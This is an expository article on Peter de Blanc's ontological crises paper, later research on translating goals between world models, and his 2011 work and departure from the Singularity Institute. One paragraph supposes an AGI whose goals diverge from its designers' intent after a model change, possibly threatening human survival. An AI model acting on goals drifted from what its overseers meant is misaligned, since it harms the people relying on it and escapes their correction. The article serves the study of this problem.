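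Two readers raised objections in a LessWrong thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing and upgrading ontologies involved so many hard philosophical problems. The goal at the third location supports this objection, since no algorithm can recover what the programmer meant by comparing only the two models. But de Blanc wrote that the aim was to open the subject, and the ambiguity is much easier to see in the corridor example than in a general discussion of values.

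The other reader asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical. The divergence is one bit when a model treats a certain event as a coin toss, but infinite when it treats a coin toss as certain. The formula compares the models in both directions and gives the same total if they swap roles, which makes the asymmetry less important. But the paper gives no argument for choosing this measure over others, and a measure that is never infinite might have split the middle location differently.

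If a translation fails, the consequences depend on what the agent does next. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on ontological crises says an AGI might no longer be able to make sense of the world at all, and would then pose no threat. This seems unlikely, since an agent would normally adopt a new model because it predicts better. In the worst case, according to the entry, an AGI that keeps acting on its old goals could threaten human survival. An AGI that revises its goals could also become dangerous, and its designers might notice the change in time to fix it, or only after something went wrong. Small errors are probably the hardest to notice, because an agent standing one location away from where its programmer wanted it would seem to be working.

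### Later work on the problem

The term now covers people as well as machines. The LessWrong entry's human example is a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on it. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with first defining the problem for artificial agents, but argues that it is several problems. Some arise from a change in the level of detail, as when subatomic theory replaces atomic theory. Others arise from context, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. The object of a goal can also turn out not to exist, such as a sister someone hoped to find. De Blanc's φ can't represent this case, because it has to match every new state to some mixture of old ones.

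*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, cites de Blanc on the case where a better model of the world lacks things people value. It treats ontological crises as one difficulty with high-level models, which include objects such as tables and chairs.

De Blanc imagined a programmer writing the first ontology by hand, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that modern agents learn their world models during training. Someone would therefore have to find out what an agent's model contains before translating a goal into or out of it. The paper presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that helps with this. If an agent keeps choosing nearly optimal actions when its environment changes in many ways, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The approach starts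 from a known utility function, so it can reveal the agent's model but not an unknown goal.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use a close relative of φ to infer people's values from feedback that may be mistaken. In one of their examples, evaluators approve of a robot hand because they think it has grasped a ball, when the hand is only in front of it. If the trainers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat the feedback as approval of grasping the ball.

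Lang and Forré describe an AI's behaviour by the strengths of various features and look for a linear map Ψ from the AI's features to the human's. If a person values behaviour in proportion to the human features, such a map can express the same values in the AI's features, just as φ carries utilities from old states to new ones. If Ψ exists and also translates the evaluators' mistaken beliefs correctly, training on their feedback can find the right weights without anyone calculating Ψ, provided the feedback covers enough different cases. Lang and Forré cite evidence that language models represent many human concepts linearly, but they call their proposals for reproducing human beliefs the most speculative part of the plan.

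Other recent work questions whether a fixed translation is enough. *Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that people and AI systems build separate pictures of the world that don't automatically align, and that designers should create a meeting point between them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) is about changes in the world itself. For instance, once millions of people use AI to write, "honesty" raises questions about authorship that didn't exist when designers encoded the value. An agent with a perfect translation between its old and new models would still face this problem, because the old goal didn't cover the new situation.

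Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, come closest to answering de Blanc's original question, though like Lang and Forré, they don't cite him. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for all the dependence between the two parts, so that once its value is known, one part gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the first agent can express its variable in terms of any variable the second agent might use if and only if each part alone determines the first agent's variable.

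The condition is necessary because the second agent could use either part of the world as its hidden variable. It is sufficient because anything that both parts reveal must be contained in whatever explains the dependence between them. The result holds approximately when the conditions are approximately true.

One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, distant chunks are nearly independent. If programmers define the goal of de Blanc's agent by this shared temperature instead of by the movement of atoms, the agent might therefore keep its goal when its model changes to quantum physics. It would still have to find the quantity in its new model that corresponds to temperature, because the theorem guarantees only that the translation exists.

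The guarantee also requires the old and new models to agree about the observations in question. They don't always agree in the corridor, where an agent walking from the left end expects to see the right end after three steps under the old model and four under the new one.

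## Paid research, departure and the record since 2011

De Blanc posted the ontological crises paper in May 2011, near the end of a short period of paid research at the Singularity Institute. Most of what is known about that period comes from notes of the Institute's conversation with GiveWell that February and from de Blanc's advertisement for new work.

### Room, board and $1,500 a month

In his notes, Karnofsky calls de Blanc a "research fellow". At the time, Jasen Murray ran a Fellows programme that brought people to the Institute for a few months. De Blanc, Murray and Steve Rayhawk each received room and board plus $1,500 a month, while the other fellows received only room and board. Karnofsky first writes that all the fellows received the $1,500, but two sentences later he limits it to these three. The staff put the programme's total cost at about $15,000 a month, of which the three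 stipends made up less than a third.

De Blanc's stipend came to $18,000 a year. The notes list four full-time employees separately, with salaries from $36,000 for Anna Salamon to $80,000 for Yudkowsky, so de Blanc's cash pay was half the lowest salary.

By September, research fellows were full-time employees. In an interview published by MIRI (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who was hired that month, names the four research fellows as Yudkowsky, Salamon, Carl Shulman and himself. They were part of a full-time staff of eight who cost $368,000 a year, or $46,000 each on average. De Blanc isn't on the list, but that alone wouldn't prove a departure, because the February notes didn't count de Blanc as full-time either.

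The job advertisement, *AGI/FAI Theorist for Hire*, is clearer. In it, de Blanc wrote that their employment at the Institute was nearly over and that the Institute had decided to let them go. The post most likely dates from spring or summer 2011, because it describes as finished some work that was still under way in February, and the September interview suggests that de Blanc had left by then.

### The literature review and a forecast

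The Institute had asked de Blanc and Rayhawk to review the existing literature on AGI and estimate when somebody would build one. De Blanc's part "got rather bogged down and proceeded slowly". By February both had moved on to other work. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), updated that August, still lists estimating the prospects for AGI as a task. The plan doesn't mention an earlier estimate, though an organisation might want to repeat one regularly.

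The review moved de Blanc "in the direction of predicting AGI soonish (5-20 years)", which from 2011 means between 2016 and 2031. A commenter thought this was much too early and asked which sources had persuaded de Blanc.

The early end of the range was wrong, since nobody had built an AGI by 2016. The late end is still five years away, and it looks far more plausible in late 2026 than it did to the commenter. According to MIRI's blog, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry on its own. Current systems can't yet do all human intellectual work, but they do some of the parts that people find hardest. It is hard to credit or fault de Blanc further because the post doesn't define AGI or give a probability for the range, and being 50% sure of a 15-year window is a very different forecast from being 95% sure.

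Another commenter asked to see the review, even unfinished, or at least its bibliography. De Blanc, or possibly Rayhawk, declined, explaining that a list of the publications they considered relevant to AGI timelines could draw researchers towards the areas most likely to produce AGI soon, "which would be bad".

Anyone could already read the publications, so releasing the list would have added only the reviewers' judgement about which of them mattered. Whether that would have been dangerous depends on how good the judgement was, and on whether AGI researchers would have taken advice from two people at a small nonprofit. One commenter pointed out that a paper on the same topic by "Ben and Seth" had a bibliography anyway, presumably referring to Ben Goertzel, the Institute's director of research until 2010, and Seth Baum.

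The refusal fit the Institute's general policy. Its staff told Karnofsky that publishing knowledge useful for building any AGI could work directly against their mission of seeing a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one. Karnofsky doubted this. He argued that a group with real insights into AGI should be able to turn some of them into harmless products, such as speech recognition or translation software, and would learn by trying whether its insights were any good. Secrecy would also have a drawback if the Institute was unlikely to solve the safety problem by itself, because outsiders who might have helped would know less. The staff disagreed with Karnofsky but said they were still discussing the question.

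### The AGI-11 demonstration

De Blanc's second project was a technology demonstration for AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence hosted by Google. The Institute wanted a presence there partly because Yudkowsky planned to attend and hoped to meet people for a future Friendly AI team. The staff also wanted papers accepted to raise the Institute's standing among researchers. A working program would have been a good answer to Karnofsky, who had told them that he saw few achievements he would call "impressive".

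De Blanc didn't finish the demonstration before the submission deadline. What it was supposed to do is unknown. The job post mentions an "incomplete AGI project" whose technical details de Blanc preferred not to publish, and this may well be the same program. If so, de Blanc was trying to impress AGI researchers without giving them technical details they could use. An audience can watch a program work without seeing its code, but such a demonstration is harder to produce than an ordinary conference paper.

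In a comment on Karnofsky's notes, Murray added that de Blanc had also submitted an ordinary paper to the conference. Its title is not known, nor is whether the organisers accepted it. The ontological crises paper is the obvious candidate, because de Blanc posted it under the Institute's name only a few months later, but nothing in the notes confirms this.

The Institute let de Blanc go "shortly afterwards". The post mentions the missed deadline in the same sentence but doesn't give it as the reason. A shortage of money is not an obvious explanation, because in February the staff said that they had no immediate plans for more funding, and within the same year they hired Shulman, Muehlhauser and a director of development, Louie Helm. The Institute was also becoming stricter about managing people. Its August plan calls for written job descriptions, goals with dates and work logs that the board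 could inspect. A review that bogged down and a demonstration that missed its deadline would have looked bad under such a system, though the plan came too late to show how anyone judged de Blanc's work.

The Institute continued to value the research itself. The same plan lists the 2009 paper on expected utility among the organisation's key achievements, without naming its author. In the September interview, Muehlhauser lists open problems in Friendly AI theory, two of which are de Blanc's subjects: how an AI can keep a consistent utility function when its ontology changes, and how to give it preferences about the external world instead of its reward signal. He also says the Institute needs mathematicians.

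### The projects in the job post

De Blanc hoped to continue as an independent researcher and asked for about $1,000 a month to get by, or $2,000 to live comfortably. The Institute had paid him a stipend halfway between the two, plus housing and food. If he didn't get the funding, he expected to take a programming job in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Apart from finishing the AGI program, de Blanc had three theoretical projects in mind. One was a paper on more realistic models of AGI that could fill the role AIXI then had in Friendly AI research. De Blanc's own theorems show why such models would be useful. The theorems apply to an agent that considers infinitely many hypotheses, but a machine with a fixed amount of memory can consider only finitely many, so its expected utilities are finite sums and always exist. However, they might still depend almost entirely on a few improbable hypotheses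 with enormous payoffs, and could change completely whenever the machine added another hypothesis. AIXI can't be used to study this problem because it never has to add one. A more realistic model might show how serious the problem is for a machine that somebody could build.

Another project was to find a formal way for an AI to reason about using physical objects around it to do calculations, as people do when they use a calculator. AIXI would not need such help, because the theory gives it unlimited computing power, but a real machine often would.

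The difficulty is that a calculator is a physical object and the answer to a sum is a mathematical fact. Suppose an agent doesn't know the thousandth decimal of pi and gives each digit a probability of 1/10. It consults a device that it believes to be right 99% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. If the device displays a 9, the agent's new probability for 9 is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.01}{9}} = 0.99$$

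The arithmetic is easy once the agent has the figure of 99%. To justify that figure, it has to infer from a description of wires and switches that they calculate pi. It also has to treat a mathematical fact as uncertain, which standard probability theory doesn't allow. The thousandth decimal follows from the definition of pi, so the right digit should already have probability 1 and the others 0. In the MIRI interview, Muehlhauser calls this "logical uncertainty" and describes it as one of the remaining fundamental problems in decision theory.

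De Blanc also wanted to take machine learning algorithms that find plausible hypotheses about data and adapt them to find policies with high expected utility. The post doesn't explain how, but there is a simple way to see that the two searches are related. A program looking for hypotheses favours those that have a high prior probability and make the observed data likely. One can put a policy π in the place of the hypothesis and its expected utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in the place of the likelihood:

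$$\text{weight}(\pi) \propto P(\pi) \times EU(\pi)^n$$

Here P(π) is a starting preference, such as one for simple policies, and n controls how selective the search is. If two equally simple policies have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a program that picks policies in proportion to their weights will choose the better one three times as often as the other when n is 1, and 243 times as often when n is 5. The scaling works only if utility is bounded, so this version would not help the agents in the 2007 paper.

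In the comments, de Blanc proposed first identifying the sets of possible policies in a particular domain, then looking for learning algorithms suited to them. De Blanc's example was the dynamic Bayesian network, a model of variables that change over time in which each variable depends directly on only some of the others. Such a network can be used to determine what an agent should do next as well as to predict what an environment will do next.

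De Blanc had also borrowed from machine learning in an earlier LessWrong post about pseudolikelihood, which approximates the joint probability of several variables by multiplying the probability of each variable given all the others. De Blanc suggested that people might think in a similar way, and that this would make them overconfident.

For example, suppose two witnesses each say "yes" half the time and agree with each other 90% of the time. The true probability that both say "yes" is 0.45, and the probability that the first says "yes" and the second "no" is 0.05. Pseudolikelihood multiplies the probability of each answer given the other, which counts the connection between the witnesses twice. It gives these cases 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After rescaling so that all four cases add up to 1, the resulting probability that the witnesses agree is 98.8% instead of 90%.

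One commenter on the job post thought the policy project was extremely important. The commenter expected quick progress in areas such as computer vision and robotics if the utility function was known. With an unknown utility function, the commenter thought the problem was about as hard as a PhD thesis, but that solving it would be a crucial step towards Friendly AI. The commenter offered to discuss ideas that might lead to a publication in a good machine learning journal. De Blanc was interested, but there is no sign of what followed.

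De Blanc also offered smaller services at negotiable prices. One was to turn a customer's informal worry into a mathematical question and try to answer it or, if it was too hard, find out why. Another was to write introductory problem sets for subjects that had no textbook. De Blanc said they were no expert at empiricism and preferred areas where they could reason formally.

### The research associates programme

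The Institute also had a Research Associates programme, which Helm had set up. The Singularity Institute's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), a fundraising appeal from 22 July, lists the programme's launch among the achievements of the previous year and a half. Associates received no salary, but the Institute supported their work on Friendly AI in other ways, such as paying for travel to conferences where they presented it.

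Associates appealed to the Institute because they cost less than full-time researchers. In its August plan, the Institute proposed to invite four to eight more associates even if donations stayed level, but to hire two more full-time researchers only if annual fundraising grew by $500,000. By the following summer, it had recruited several associates, according to Muehlhauser (2012). The associates published four peer-reviewed papers in 2012: one by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, one by Daniel Dewey, whom de Blanc had advised, and two by Bill Hibbard.

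The programme would have suited someone with de Blanc's interests who had just lost a stipend, although it couldn't have replaced the money. The appeal, the plan and the interview don't name de Blanc as an associate, so they can't confirm whether de Blanc held the role or for how long. If de Blanc did become an associate, it was probably as the paid fellowship ended or afterwards, because associates were by definition unsalaried.

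### After the job post

Other people may share de Blanc's name, so a later paper or job counts as evidence only if something connects it to the same person. The earlier documents are easy to connect because the job post refers readers to de Blanc's papers and gives a contact address at the domain of the blog Space and Games, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* attributes to the Temple mathematics graduate.

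Nothing after 2011 has such a connection. The job post is first in de Blanc's list of LessWrong posts and is apparently the most recent. It is unknown whether de Blanc found funding, took the programming job or finished any of the projects.
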